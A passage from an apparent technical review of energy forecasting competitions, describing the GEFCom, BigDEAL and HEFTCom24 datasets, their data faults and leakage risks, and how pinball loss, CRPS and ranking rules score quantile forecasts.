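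Hong built GEFCom2014-E from data published by ISO New England, which runs the grid in six north-eastern American states. He warns against treating it and ISO New England data as two independent tests. The mistake is easy to make because the list of public datasets on his blog (Hong, 2016) has separate entries for them. GEFCom2017 also uses ISO New England data, from 2003 to 2016, which covers the whole period of GEFCom2014-E. A model trained on one GEFCom dataset and tested on the other may therefore have been trained on the values it is tested on. Loads in GEFCom2014-E are mostly a few thousand megawatts, while New England's total reaches about 20,000, so the series is probably one zone or a combination of a few.

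A second problem is that some papers use the name "GEFCom2014" for either dataset. *Interpretable modeling for short- and medium-term electricity load forecasting* (2020) calls its data only "GEFCom2014", but the loads run from 2006 to 2014, the dates of the extended version. Readers can tell the datasets apart by the years or by the size of the scores. Losses on GEFCom2014-E are about seven times larger than on GEFCom2014-L because the loads are far larger, not because the forecasts are worse.

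### GEFCom2017: New England by zone

GEFCom2017 started with a qualifying match on ISO New England's eight load zones. Five are whole states (Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont, Connecticut and Rhode Island), and the other three divide Massachusetts. Entrants also forecast the totals for Massachusetts and New England, making ten series. They gave nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, for each series in every hour of a month. The inputs are hourly load, air temperature and dew point, a measure of humidity that helps to predict air conditioning use. One track limited entrants to these inputs and the calendar, and another let them use any data.

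Hong's rules set six rounds between December 2016 and February 2017. Entrants forecast January and April 2017 in one round each, and February and March in two rounds each, with deadlines about two weeks apart. Hong expected a month of new data to arrive between the two deadlines, because ISO New England usually publishes each month's load in the first half of the following month. But the benchmark's losses were identical in both February rounds and differed by less than 1% between the two March rounds. *Automatic Model Building in GEFCom 2017 Qualifying Match* (Dolinský, Starovská and Tóth, 2019), an account of a winning entry, lists these scores by zone and round. The dataset therefore offers four separate test months, all in winter and spring.

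The delay in publishing load data made the forecasts harder than those in GEFCom2014-L. The latest available data ended one or two full months before the month being forecast, whereas in 2014 they ran up to the day before that month began. Someone repeating the competition should keep this gap.

Several faults need attention before modelling:

- In the older files, the hour that clocks skip in March has a load of zero, which breaks any model that takes logarithms. The repeated hour in November is counted double. Dolinský and colleagues replaced the zero with the average of the neighbouring hours and halved the November value. Data from 2016 on don't need this.
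- Temperatures for 2003 are incomplete, and the Massachusetts total has none of its own. Dolinský and colleagues used the six series from its three zones.
- ISO New England may revise its load figures later. Hong scored entries against the version available at the time, so a fresh download may not reproduce the published scores exactly.

New England's demand had also been falling slowly for years. Dolinský and colleagues tested their method with and without a variable for the long-term trend. Their forecasts were on average 12% better than the Vanilla benchmark with the variable and 3% worse without it. A new method that does well on this data may do so because of how it handles the trend, so it's worth comparing it with a rival that has the same trend adjustment.

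Hong and colleagues published the data with their 2019 paper and provide a free copy. ISO New England's website has the original annual files. Because the zones are real places, researchers can add weather forecasts from other archives, which they can't do with GEFCom2014-L.

The final match was open only to the best qualifiers, who had to forecast load at a few hundred delivery points, where an American utility hands over power. Hong warned entrants to expect anomalies and load transfers, in which a utility moves customers from one delivery point to another. A transfer makes one series jump and another drop on the same day, and weather variables can't explain the change. The final match suits research on forecasting many small, messy series at once, but has fewer entrants to compare with.

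### Load hierarchies and why the zones should add up

A load hierarchy is a set of load series in which the higher ones are sums of the lower ones. In GEFCom2017, three zones add up to Massachusetts, and Massachusetts and the other five states add up to New England. The published figures add up almost exactly. One contestant found differences of up to 3 MWh between the total and the sum of the zones.

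When each series is forecast separately, the zone forecasts usually won't sum to the forecast for the total. Suppose the zone forecasts for tomorrow evening sum to 14,000 MW and the forecast for the total is 14,600 MW. An operator who used the total to schedule power stations and the zone forecasts to check the lines between zones would have plans that don't match. The easiest solution is to forecast the zones and add them up, as Ben Taieb and Hyndman did in 2012. This isn't always the most accurate method, because small areas are harder to predict than large ones.

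Quantiles complicate this, because the zones' 90% quantiles don't have to add up to the total's 90% quantile. Probabilistic forecasts are consistent when the distribution for the total matches that of the sum of the zones' loads, allowing for how those loads vary together. Loads in New England's zones mostly rise and fall together, since a cold spell covers them all. In Dolinský and colleagues' January forecasts, the eight zones' pinball losses summed to 354, and the loss for all of New England was 339. If the errors in different zones had been independent, many would have cancelled out, and the total's loss would have been around 144 (the square root of the sum of the squared zone losses).

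One way to get consistent quantiles is to run all eight zone models with the same past year's weather, add up the loads, repeat this for each past year, and then take quantiles. Using a different year for each zone would make the range for New England much too narrow.

Ziel points out that the GEFCom2017 score had no penalty for forecasts that failed to add up, and both Ziel and Dolinský's team modelled the ten series separately. Anyone using the data to promote a hierarchical method will have to measure consistency themselves, because the leaderboard does not measure it.

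### Three competitions that asked for single values

GEFCom2012's load track was the first of the series to use a hierarchy. It has hourly loads for 20 zones of an American utility from January 2004 to June 2008, and temperatures from 11 stations. Entrants did not know where the zones or stations were, so they had to work out which station suited which zone. They predicted nine separate weeks, for each zone and for the total. Eight of these weeks were gaps in the record, and entrants had the load before and after each gap and the temperatures during it. Ben Taieb and Hyndman also used the load after each gap, by running a second model backwards in time, though a real forecaster would not have that data.

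They also found several faults in the zone data. Zones 3 and 7 have identical loads, and zone 2's load is exactly 92.68% of theirs, so a study that averages results over all 20 zones counts one series three times. The load in zone 9 is erratic and unrelated to temperature, and the load in zone 10 jumps in 2008.

Researchers can't recreate the Kaggle leaderboard, because Kaggle scored entries on random subsets of hours that it never identified. Hong (2016), in *GEFCom2012 Load Forecasting Data*, suggests ignoring the competition's set-up and using four full years, for example by training on three and forecasting the fourth. The winning teams beat the Vanilla benchmark by about 30%, and Hong regards a similar improvement as a sign of a decent complete model. Researchers who study a single component, such as holidays, should expect a much smaller improvement. As with the wind data, the Kaggle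 copy and the R version, *gefcom2012_load*, lack the solutions.

In the post-COVID competition of 2021, most of the training data reflected a pattern of demand that no longer applied. The dataset, which Farrokhabadi and colleagues published with their paper, is useful for testing methods that must adapt quickly, but it is a poor guide to accuracy in ordinary times.

The BigDEAL Challenge 2022 asked teams to forecast the size and timing of each day's peak load. Its qualifying match used data from one American utility, with four temperature series that the organisers called virtual weather stations. These are probably the mean, median, minimum and maximum over several real stations, the four statistics that *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting* (2023) lists. About 40 teams completed each track, but according to *BigDEAL Challenge 2022 Qualifying Match Results*, only 14 beat the Recency Benchmark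 in any of them.

The final covered three local distribution companies, with load and measured temperatures for 2015 to 2017 and day-ahead temperature forecasts for 2018. GEFCom's load datasets have no such forecasts, so this final is closer to a utility's daily work. But the final supplied no past temperature forecasts, so entrants could not learn how large the forecast errors usually were.

The timing of the daily peak is hard to score fairly. Donaldson and colleagues found that the hour of the peak varied from day to day by about an hour in summer but by about six in winter, when morning and evening loads can be almost equal. If the evening peak is a fraction of a percent higher than the morning's, a forecast that places the peak in the morning is wrong by eight hours or more, even though its load values are nearly perfect. In September 2018, a hurricane cut power to customers. Donaldson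 and colleagues' models had an average error in peak size of around 8% in the September–October round, compared with about 5% over the whole year. Results on this dataset should be reported with and without the days of the hurricane, 14 to 17 September.

### Which load dataset to use

| Dataset | Place and target | Data period | Weather inputs | Forecast asked for | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
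| GEFCom2012 | 20 zones of a US utility and their total | 2004 to mid-2008 | 11 stations, measured | Single values for 9 weeks | Duplicate zones; leaderboard can't be recreated |
| GEFCom2014-L | One anonymous utility | Load 2005–2011, temperature from 2001 | 25 stations, measured | 99 quantiles, one month ahead, 12 scored tasks | No locations; very weak benchmark |
| GEFCom2014-E | One series made from New England data | Load 2006–2014, temperature from 2004 | Measured temperature | 99 quantiles, one year ahead, 5 tasks | Overlaps with GEFCom2017 |
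| GEFCom2017 qualifying match | 8 New England zones and 2 totals | 2003 to April 2017 | Measured temperature and dew point by zone | 9 quantiles, one month at a time, 6 rounds | Clock changes; only 4 distinct test months |
| Post-COVID competition | One city | Before and after lockdowns | Weather data | Single values, day ahead | Unusual period |
| BigDEAL final | 3 US distribution companies | 2015–2018 | 6 stations, measured; day-ahead forecasts for 2018 | Size, time and shape of daily peaks | Hurricane; no past temperature forecasts |

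GEFCom2014-L is the best place to start testing a new method of forecasting load quantiles. It is small, it has twelve scored months covering every season, and several entrants have published their month-by-month results. GEFCom2017 is a good second test, since Hong's warning about shared data applies only to the extended version. It is also the better choice for research on hierarchies, because its zones are real places with their own temperatures and none duplicates another.

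GEFCom2014-E is worth using for year-ahead forecasts, but studies should not pair it with GEFCom2017. A study that needs both should end its New England training data at the end of the year before each test year.

None of these competitions ranked quantile forecasts of day-ahead load. The BigDEAL final has the most realistic inputs, but a researcher who fits quantiles to it must also run the rival methods for comparison. The GEFCom data also work for ex-post day-ahead tests, provided the researcher states that the temperatures were measured, not forecast. In those tests, every model's prediction intervals will be too narrow for real use because they leave out the error in the temperature forecast.

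## Designing the test: what entrants may know and when

Two researchers can use the same dataset and run very different tests. January's load is harder to forecast two weeks before the month begins than one day ahead, and much easier for someone who already has the month's measured temperatures. Anyone repeating or designing a competition has to decide what forecasters may know and when they must submit.

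### Replaying the past or forecasting the future

The organisers of GEFCom2014 and EEM20 used historical data, which they held in full from the start and released one task at a time. *Preview Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014* (Hong, 2014) gives the planned dates for GEFCom2014 as 15 August to 15 December 2014, which left about a week for each of the 15 tasks. The load tasks covered 15 months from about three years earlier, so a competition run this way can cover every season in a few months.

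GEFCom2017's qualifying match and HEFTCom24 were live. A live competition lasts at least as long as the period it covers, and HEFTCom24's three months include no summer or autumn. Scores can also come late. GEFCom2017's teams submitted their April forecasts by 28 February, but the leaderboard could not be completed until 18 May, two days after ISO New England released April's load (Hong, 2017).

When a competition replays past data, the outcomes are already recorded somewhere, and entrants might find them. GEFCom2014's organisers guarded against this by hiding where the data came from. EEM20 shifted the dates, which gave weaker protection because a dishonest entrant could have matched the training year to Sweden's public record and then looked up the year to be forecast.

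Weather inputs can leak future information less obviously. GEFCom2014's entrants received a month of day-ahead wind forecasts at once. Many wind models use the forecasts for the hours just after the target hour as well as the hour itself, because a front may arrive earlier than predicted. For 11 pm on 3 June, those later hours fall on 4 June, and their forecasts come from a weather run made a day later, which no real forecaster would have had. Every entrant could use these later forecasts, and they matter for only a few hours a day, so they probably made little difference to the ranking. But they make the scores slightly better than the same method would achieve in daily use.

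A live deadline closes these routes, so the main remaining worry is inside information. Ørsted, which operates Hornsea 1, sponsored HEFTCom24 and would know about problems at the wind farm before anyone else. The rules on IEEE DataPort therefore made staff of Ørsted and of rebase.energy, which ran the platform, ineligible for prizes. Only rebase.energy's staff could see the submissions before the competition ended.

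Accidents can also disrupt live tests. Browell and colleagues started HEFTCom24 on 1 February 2024 and only then discovered the cable fault of 19 January. The fault had appeared in the notices that energy companies must publish about plant availability, but neither the organisers nor the teams were following them. The organisers restarted the competition on 20 February, and by the end there had been 64 notices about the farm's export limit. HEFTCom24's scores therefore partly measure how well teams followed the notices. That skill matters to a trading desk, but it makes statistical methods harder to compare. Anyone planning a live competition should add such notices to the data feed before it opens.

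A platform that runs continuously can test forecasts in every season. The Belgian grid operator Elia runs one, Predico, where forecasters submit the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for every quarter-hour. According to Predico's *Preparing session forecast*, the platform rejects late entries and counts a day only if the forecaster has submitted forecasts for all of it.

### One day before the 09:20 deadline

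A HEFTCom24 team forecasting Saturday 23 March 2024 had to submit by 09:20 UTC on Friday 22 March, when the day-ahead auction closed. Nord Pool, a company that runs such auctions, starts each delivery day at 23:00 UK time the evening before (*Day-ahead Market Regulations GB Market*). The first half-hour to forecast therefore began at 23:00 on Friday.

Pu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024*, describe the entry of GEB, the student team that finished fourth in forecasting. The newest weather run they could normally use was the one from 00:00 UTC on the day of submission, so Saturday lay 23 to 47 hours ahead of it. They also give the usual delays in the other data. This is what a team would typically have had:

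| Information | Latest available at 09:20 on Friday 22 March | What a careless rerun might use |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | The 00:00 run that day | Runs from later on Friday, or from Saturday |
| Hornsea 1's output | About Friday 15 March | Output up to Friday evening |
| East England's solar output | Thursday 21 March | Friday's output |
| Electricity prices | 17 or 18 March | Saturday's auction prices |
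| Notices of reduced capacity | Everything published by 09:20 | Later notices that revised the limit |

The auction set Saturday's prices after the deadline, so a rerun that includes them can appear to predict that day's shutdown at Hornsea 1, which no team anticipated.

Mistakes are easiest to make with the weather files. For each half-hour, the archive holds forecasts from several successive runs. A program that picks the newest one for 6 pm on Saturday will take a run from Saturday itself, but teams in the competition had to use one issued 42 hours before that time. Nobody could gain from the later run during the live competition, because it did not exist yet, but a team could still harm its own forecasts by training its model on the newest runs. The model would learn to rely too heavily on the weather forecast, and its ranges would be too narrow in the competition. Pu and colleagues avoided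 this by testing their models only on 00:00 runs, 23 to 47 hours ahead.

They took the same care with power data that arrived late. East England's solar capacity had grown from 2,609 to 2,741 MW, so a model trained on the historical data underestimated solar output. Each day they refitted a correction to the newest output data. When they tested the correction afterwards, they kept the same gap as in the competition, using data up to day D to forecast day D+2. The correction cut the solar pinball loss by 10%. Testing it without the gap would probably have overstated the gain.

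The benchmark method needs the same restrictions as entrants, or it has an unfair advantage. In the post-COVID load competition of 2021, the benchmark predicted each day's load by copying the latest complete day of the same type (weekday, Saturday or Sunday) available at 8 am the day before, according to the competition's page on IEEE DataPort. For a Tuesday, it copied the previous Friday, because Monday's data were still incomplete at 8 am on Monday.

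### Which data entrants may use

Entrants in both tracks of GEFCom2017 faced the same forecasting problem. Hong limited the defined-data track to ISO New England's load and temperature data and the calendar, but did not restrict the data entrants could use in the open-data track.

Limiting entrants to specified data makes it easier to tell whether a better score comes from a better method, and lets anyone repeat the work later without buying data. But the organiser has to rule on many small cases. Hong let teams mark the days around holidays but not local events such as Saint Patrick's Day, and forbade sunrise and sunset times because entrants would have to look them up. Teams could make their own weather forecasts from past temperatures but could not use anyone else's. A researcher who adds sunset times to a model and compares its score with the defined-data leaderboard is using information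 those teams were not allowed to use.

Letting entrants use outside data is closer to practice, since a company would use any weather forecast worth buying, but it makes it harder to explain why someone won. HEFTCom24's winner was SVK, a team from the Swedish grid operator Svenska kraftnät. Browell and colleagues report that SVK added a Norwegian weather ensemble to the two models the organisers supplied, and that this reduced its pinball loss by 8% in tests on 2023 data. Its final loss was 22.18 MWh, against 23.18 for UI BUD, which used no extra weather data. If the gain was the same in 2024, SVK would have scored about 24.1 without the extra ensemble and finished second. The result is good evidence for SVK's whole system, but it doesn't show that its statistical method was better than UI BUD's.

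Hong expected forecasts in the open-data track to be more accurate. Comparing the two leaderboards is a poor way to check this because different teams entered the two tracks. Better evidence would come from teams that entered both with the same method, which the rules allowed. A new competition could require every open-data team to submit a second forecast, made with the same method but only the supplied data.

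Letting entrants use outside data is a problem when a competition replays a past period. They could use measured weather for the test period, or a model pretrained on data from it, and the organisers would have to read their code to find out. HEFTCom24 avoided this by running live, but anyone who now repeats it with outside data needs to know when each file was issued, as well as the hour it describes.

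### Missed days and drop-out

HEFTCom24 asked for 90 submissions on consecutive days, and GEFCom2017 for six in two and a half months. The difference shows in the number of teams that finished:

| | GEFCom2017, defined data | GEFCom2017, open data | HEFTCom24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams registered | 177 for both tracks | 177 for both tracks | Over 170 |
| Submitted at least once | 73 | 26 | 66 |
| Completed | 53 (73%) | 20 (77%) | 24 (36%) |
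| Needed to complete | 4 of 6 rounds | 4 of 6 rounds | 85 of 90 days and a report |

In both competitions, more than half of the registered teams apparently never submitted a forecast. The difference between the competitions arose later, partly because GEFCom2017 let teams miss a third of the rounds.

The published HEFTCom24 results have 66 rows, two of them for the organisers' own entries. Of the other 64 teams, 34 missed more than five days and six submitted often enough but did not send the required report, so 30 teams, rather than 24, kept forecasting to the end. One of the six, ProbProfit, submitted every day and would have had a respectable average loss of 29.47 MWh, but an error in a single 40% quantile, for one half-hour on 16 May, raised it to 2.6 billion MWh. The rules limited market bids to between 0 and 1,800 MWh, and the same limit on forecasts would have caught the mistake.

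According to Browell and colleagues, teams typically dropped out after a poor start. The finishers are therefore a stronger group than the entrants, and a middling rank among them understates how well a team did against the whole field. Drop-out also weakens conclusions about methods, because information about them comes from 37 team reports. If a type of model failed early and its users left without writing a report, it is missing from the comparison. It is also impossible to tell whether a team left because its method was bad or because it ran out of time. Several teams said that building a working system took longer than they expected.

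The competition filled missed days with the benchmark's forecasts, because scoring each team only on the days it submitted would reward teams for skipping difficult ones. The benchmark's average loss was 53.58 MWh, so the penalty for missing a day was large. BridgeForCast missed one day and finished fifth with 25.34, just behind GEB with 25.16. If the benchmark's loss that day was close to its average, BridgeForCast averaged 25.02 on the other 89 days, and the missed day dropped it out of fourth place. Five missed days would have raised SVK's average to about 23.9 and lost it the competition.

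The same rule makes the bottom half of the results table nearly meaningless. One team missed 89 of the 90 days, so its average loss of 53.56 is almost entirely the benchmark's. Two ranked teams that finished the competition scored worse. Anyone using the table to compare methods should drop the teams that missed many days and rescore the rest on the days they all submitted.

A new competition can ask less of entrants and still use live forecasting. GEFCom2017 paid $200 to the best team in each round of each track, which gave a team with a bad first month a reason to stay. Browell and colleagues like having several rounds with their own prizes, but warn that each must be long enough for skill to outweigh luck. They also mention competitions in which teams submit software instead of forecasts. The organisers can then run the software every day, although companies may not want to hand over their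 code.

### Ranking a method once the answers are public

Several papers use GEFCom2014's published outcomes to work out where a new method would have finished.

Phipps, Heidrich and colleagues (2023) re-created the competition's electricity price track in *Creating Probabilistic Forecasts from Arbitrary Deterministic Forecasts using Conditional Invertible Neural Networks*. Their method turns any single-value forecast into a range. A neural network learns a reversible conversion between the data and a bell curve. The method converts the forecast, adds random noise to many copies of the result, and converts them back. The amount of noise sets the width of the range, and they chose it using the three unscored trial tasks. This was good practice because it kept the scored tasks out of the tuning.

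They tried the method with six different single-value forecasters and ranked each as if it were the only new entrant. The six would have placed third, fourth, fourth, fourth, sixth and ninth against the 14 teams of 2014. An entrant in 2014 would have had to pick one of the six without seeing the results, and a random pick would have finished fifth on average. The third-placed version also used a type of neural network that dates from 2021. They argue that these ranks, if anything, understate the method, because they used default settings and no special preparation of the data, unlike the leading teams. That is a fair point about effort, but reporting six attempts still gave them an advantage. The margins were also small. The best version scored 67.4 and the team it displaced scored 67.1, over only 12 scored days.

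Pernigo, Sen and Baroli (2024) did the same for the load track in *Probabilistic energy forecasting through quantile regression in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*. They used kernel quantile regression, which predicts each quantile from how closely an hour resembles past hours in temperature, time and date. Two versions would have finished 10th and 11th out of 362.

A method can rank tenth out of 362 and still do worse than a standard linear regression. Averaged over the twelve months, the two versions of Pernigo and colleagues' method had losses of 8.60 and 8.67. The plain Vanilla regression, which Ziel and Liu ran on the same months, scored 8.05, and Tololo, one of the top teams, scored 7.51. Pernigo and colleagues' method probably did worse because it reduced past temperatures to a single average for each hour, which leaves out most of the uncertainty about the weather. Its rank is also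 less impressive than it looks, because the 362 competitors were probably not all active. In the scores for January 2011, two well-placed teams have exactly the same loss as the benchmark, 18.7384, presumably because they did not submit that month and received its score. Many of the 362 may have done this in most months.

Even careful authors can score better in hindsight. After HEFTCom24, Pu and colleagues reran their final method on the competition period, keeping to the 00:00 weather runs. It scored 24.29, which was 3.5% better than their live score of 25.16 and would have beaten the third-placed team's 24.64. The people, the data and most of the method were the same, but they had improved the method during the competition, so the early weeks of their live score came from weaker versions. A later paper that beats a live entrant by 3% is therefore weak evidence of a better method.

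These steps make a retrospective rank fairer:

1. Rescore the organisers' benchmark forecasts. For GEFCom2014's load track, January 2011 should give 18.74. If it doesn't, there is a mistake in the scoring code or the data.
2. Release the data to the model as the organisers released them to entrants, including publication delays, and refit it for each task.
3. Make every choice on the trial tasks or on earlier data. This includes the type of model and its inputs as well as its settings.
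4. Freeze the code and run the scored tasks once. If several versions have to be run, report them all and name the one chosen beforehand.
5. Run a strong simple method, such as the Vanilla regression for load, under the same conditions, and report the improvement over it next to the rank.
6. Count only teams that submitted in every scored task, and say how many there were.

A reader still has to trust that the author followed steps 3 and 4. Live forecasts avoid this problem and don't need a competition. ISO New England still publishes its load data every month, so a researcher can deposit forecasts for the coming month in a public archive that records the date, then score them when the data come out.

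## Scoring quantile forecasts and ranking entrants

All four probabilistic competitions scored quantile forecasts with the pinball loss. Their organisers turned the losses into rankings in four different ways, so a team's place depended partly on the ranking method.

### The pinball loss

Take a quantile forecast q with a stated probability τ, such as 10%, and an outcome y. The loss is:

- τ × (y − q) if the outcome is at or above the forecast
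- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below it

For a 10% quantile forecast, the pinball loss is 2 MW if the outcome is 20 MW above the forecast and 18 MW if it is 20 MW below. For the median, the loss is half the absolute error.

A forecaster minimizes expected loss by giving the true quantile. Let F be the probability that the outcome falls below the forecast q. Raising q slightly increases the loss by 1 − τ per MW with probability F and reduces it by τ per MW with probability 1 − F. The expected change per MW is therefore F(1 − τ) − (1 − F)τ = F − τ. Raising q helps while F is below τ and hurts once F is above it, so the expected loss is lowest where F equals τ, which is the definition of the τ-quantile.

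A score with this property is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Each quantile has its own minimum, so the average over several quantiles is proper too. (Doing best on average and having the best chance of a prize are different aims.)

The trader in the Hornsea example faced the same calculation. Each missing MWh cost £40 and each unsold one £10. These costs are exactly £50 times the pinball loss at the 20% level, so the best bid was the 20% quantile.

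A model fitted to one loss can do badly on another. In *Evaluation of Wind Power Forecasts*, Messner, Pinson and colleagues fitted the same simple regression to one GEFCom2014 wind farm with different losses and tested it on 6,789 later hours. The version fitted to the pinball loss for the 30% quantile scored 5.67% of capacity on that loss, against 6.61% for the version fitted to absolute error. On absolute error, the pinball version scored 15.29% and the absolute-error version 13.54%. Entrants in these competitions therefore had good reason to train on the pinball loss.

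### A wide forecast and a narrow one

Forecasts A and B are for the same hour. Forecast A gives 40, 60 and 90 MW as its 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, and forecast B gives 55, 60 and 65 MW.

| Outcome | Forecast | Loss at 10% | Loss at 50% | Loss at 90% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 MW | A | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.33 |
| 70 MW | B | 1.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.67 |
| 62 MW | A | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.00 |
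| 62 MW | B | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.67 |

The medians are equal, so the difference comes from the outer quantiles. The losses at 10% and 90% add up to a tenth of the interval's width plus any distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval. A's interval is 50 MW wide, so its loss from these two quantiles is 5 MW even when the outcome lies inside. B's is only 1 MW when the outcome lies inside its interval, so B scores better as long as the outcome misses that interval by less than 4 MW, which covers any outcome between 51 and 69 MW.

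Outside that range, B's losses grow quickly. At 30 MW, the loss on its outer quantiles is 26 MW, compared with 15 MW for A. One hour is not enough to tell which forecaster judged the uncertainty better, because a narrow forecast usually scores well until an outcome falls outside its range.

### The CRPS and its factor of two

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, applies to a whole predicted distribution. Phipps and colleagues give the usual formula:

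CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the predicted probability that the outcome is at or below z. The second term is 0 for z below the outcome and 1 for z at or above it. A perfect forecast would match this step exactly and score zero.

The CRPS also equals twice the pinball loss integrated over all levels from 0 to 100%. A single-value forecast of 60 MW with an outcome of 70 MW illustrates the factor of two. The cumulative distribution functions of the forecast and the outcome differ by 1 between 60 and 70 MW and agree everywhere else, so the CRPS is 10 MW. The pinball loss at level τ is 10τ MW, which averages 5 MW over all levels, half the CRPS. Some software already includes the factor of two in its pinball loss. Scoring a median forecast against a known outcome shows which version the software uses, because the plain loss is half the absolute error.

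GEFCom2014's load benchmark gave the previous year's load for every quantile, so by the same check, its loss of 18.74 for January 2011 means the load differed from the previous January's by 37.5 MW on average.

### Nine quantiles or ninety-nine

GEFCom2014 averages the loss over 99 quantiles and the other competitions average it over nine, so their scores are not comparable, even for the same forecast of the same quantity. If output is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 MW and the forecaster knows this, the expected loss is 8.42 MW averaged over 99 quantiles and 9.17 MW, or 9% more, averaged over nine. The nine-quantile average is higher because it leaves out the levels near 0 and 100%, where losses are small.

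Doubling the sum of the nine quantile losses and dividing by ten, rather than nine, gives a better estimate of the CRPS. In the example, the result is 8.25 MW, close to the exact 8.33 MW. By this method, the HEFTCom24 winner's average loss of 22.18 MWh corresponds to a CRPS of about 40 MWh.

Nine quantiles from 10% to 90% leave the tails unscored. Two HEFTCom24 teams could submit the same nine quantiles, disagree about the chance of the wind farm shutting down, and receive identical scores. Using 99 quantiles might seem to solve this, and Hyndsight's *Global energy forecasting competitions*, a post by one of GEFCom2014's organisers, describes the 99 values and the natural upper and lower limits as the full predicted distribution.

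The tails hardly affect the score, though. In the example with output spread evenly from 0 to 100 MW, the 18 levels below 10% and above 90% make up 18% of the quantiles but only 5% of the expected loss. If the distribution is a bell curve, they make up about 6% of the loss. A forecaster could set the lowest nine quantiles to the 10% value and the highest nine to the 90% value, which implies that output can never fall outside the 80% interval. The average loss would rise by 0.3% for the even spread and 0.8% for the bell curve.

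Anyone who needs accurate tail forecasts, such as an operator setting reserves, should score the 1% or 5% quantile separately. This takes a lot of data, because only about seven hourly outcomes in a month should fall below a correct 1% quantile.

### When quantiles cross

A 40% quantile must not be higher than the 50% quantile, but many methods can produce forecasts that break this rule. This problem, called quantile crossing, usually happens when a forecaster fits a separate model for each level. Landry, Erlinger and colleagues (2016) did so in their winning entry to the wind track, described in *Probabilistic gradient boosting machines for GEFCom2014 wind forecasting*. Each model has its own errors, which can put neighbouring quantiles in the wrong order when they are close together. Sparse data makes crossing more likely. To save computing time, Haben and Giasemidis fitted their quantile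 regression for each hour of the day to 500 days of load, which left only about five observations above the 99% quantile.

The simplest way to fix crossed quantiles, which Haben and Giasemidis used, is to sort the values for each hour into increasing order. Sorting can never worsen a score that weights all levels equally. For level τ, forecast value q and outcome y, the pinball loss equals τ × (y − q) plus the amount, if any, by which q exceeds y. The second part doesn't depend on the level, so swapping two values between levels leaves its total unchanged. When the swap moves the smaller value to the lower level, the total of the first part falls by the difference between the levels times the difference between the values, whatever the outcome.

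For example, suppose the 40% quantile is 52 MW and the 50% quantile is 49 MW. Swapping them reduces the sum of the two losses by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 MW. The sum falls from 8.7 to 8.4 if the outcome is 60 MW, and from 1.7 to 1.4 if it is 50 MW. In a competition with nine quantiles, that lowers the hour's average loss by about 0.03 MW, so small crossings barely affect a ranking. They still matter to users, since a trading program may fail if given an interval of negative width.

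Other methods prevent crossing in the first place. *A Novel Smoothed Loss and Penalty Function for Noncrossing Composite Quantile Estimation* trains one neural network for all quantile levels and adds a penalty whenever two quantiles cross. In GEFCom2017, Dolinský and colleagues took 13 years of past temperatures, shifted each year by up to three days in either direction, and ran all 91 versions through their load model. They needed no special step to prevent crossing because they read every quantile off the same list of 91 loads.

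Combining forecasts with weights that vary by quantile level can make the quantiles cross, even if they don't cross in any of the original forecasts. It is therefore safest to sort the quantiles after all other adjustments.

### From losses to a ranking

The four competitions combined their losses as follows:

| Competition | Score for one task | How tasks were combined | Missed or bad entries |
|---|---|---|---|
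| GEFCom2014 | Percentage improvement over the benchmark | Weighted average, weights rising from 1 to 12 | Replaced with a score based on the team's other ranks |
| GEFCom2017 | Percentage improvement over Vanilla, averaged over ten series | Average of six rounds, the last counted twice | Four of six rounds required |
| EEM20 | Average loss over four regions, in MW | Average of the best five of six tasks | Worst task dropped |
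| HEFTCom24 | Loss in MWh per half-hour | Average over all 90 days | Missed days filled with the benchmark |

#### GEFCom2014: improvement over the benchmark

GEFCom2014's organisers first planned to rank teams by a trimmed mean of their losses, which leaves out the most extreme ones. Hong (2014) explains that they dropped this plan because it ignored how widely scores varied from task to task. Instead, they scored each task by the percentage by which a team beat the benchmark. The weights rose from 1 for the first scored task to 12 for the last, to favour teams that improved during the competition. The weights add up to 78, so the last four tasks made up 54% of the rating.

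Hong's description covers the whole competition, and Haben and Giasemidis confirm it for the load track, where weights increased in equal steps from the fourth task to the last. For the price track, *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) lists several teams' results by task, so the weights can be checked. Weights of 1 to 12 reproduce the ratings of C3 Green Team (65.0%) and E.S. Mangalova (59.3%). Phipps and colleagues describe the ranking as weighted by task number, which could mean weights of 4 to 15, but those would give 65.5% and 58.8%. For the wind track, Hong's description is the only evidence, so anyone rebuilding that ranking should first check the formula against a published team's rating.

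Phipps and colleagues also print the formula for a task's score as the team's loss divided by the benchmark's. The score should be the improvement over the benchmark, which is one minus that ratio, so someone who codes the formula as printed and ranks the highest score first will order the teams backwards.

Percentages have their own drawback of hiding differences between teams when the benchmark is very poor. In the price track's ninth scored task, C3 Green Team beat the benchmark by 97.1% and Arkadiy Strelnikov by 98.5%. C3's loss was therefore nearly twice Strelnikov's, but the gap added only 0.2 points to the difference in their final ratings. In the next task, where the benchmark was hard to beat, C3 did 7.9% worse than it and Strelnikov did 17.6% better, and that gap added 3.3 points. Tasks with a good benchmark therefore had far more influence on the ranking than their weights suggest.

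Because the load track's benchmark was weak, a team could also finish high without beating a plain regression. Bidong Liu, co-author of Ziel and Liu, finished in the top eight with a higher average loss than the Vanilla regression, even when Ziel and Liu fitted Vanilla to only five years of data (8.32).

Hong gave teams substitute scores for missing and faulty entries. He found each team's second-worst rank among its valid entries and used the score of the team that held that rank in the week in question. A team whose two worst ranks were 12th and 8th would get the 8th-placed team's score. A faulty entry could never rank below the benchmark, but a missing one could. The low weights on the early tasks also reduced the effect of a slow start.

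#### GEFCom2017: averaging percentages over zones

*GEFCom2017* (Hong, 2016) again ranked teams by their improvement over a benchmark, but used a much stronger benchmark, the Vanilla regression. The organisers calculated the percentage improvement for each of the ten load series and averaged the results, so that New England's total didn't outweigh Vermont.

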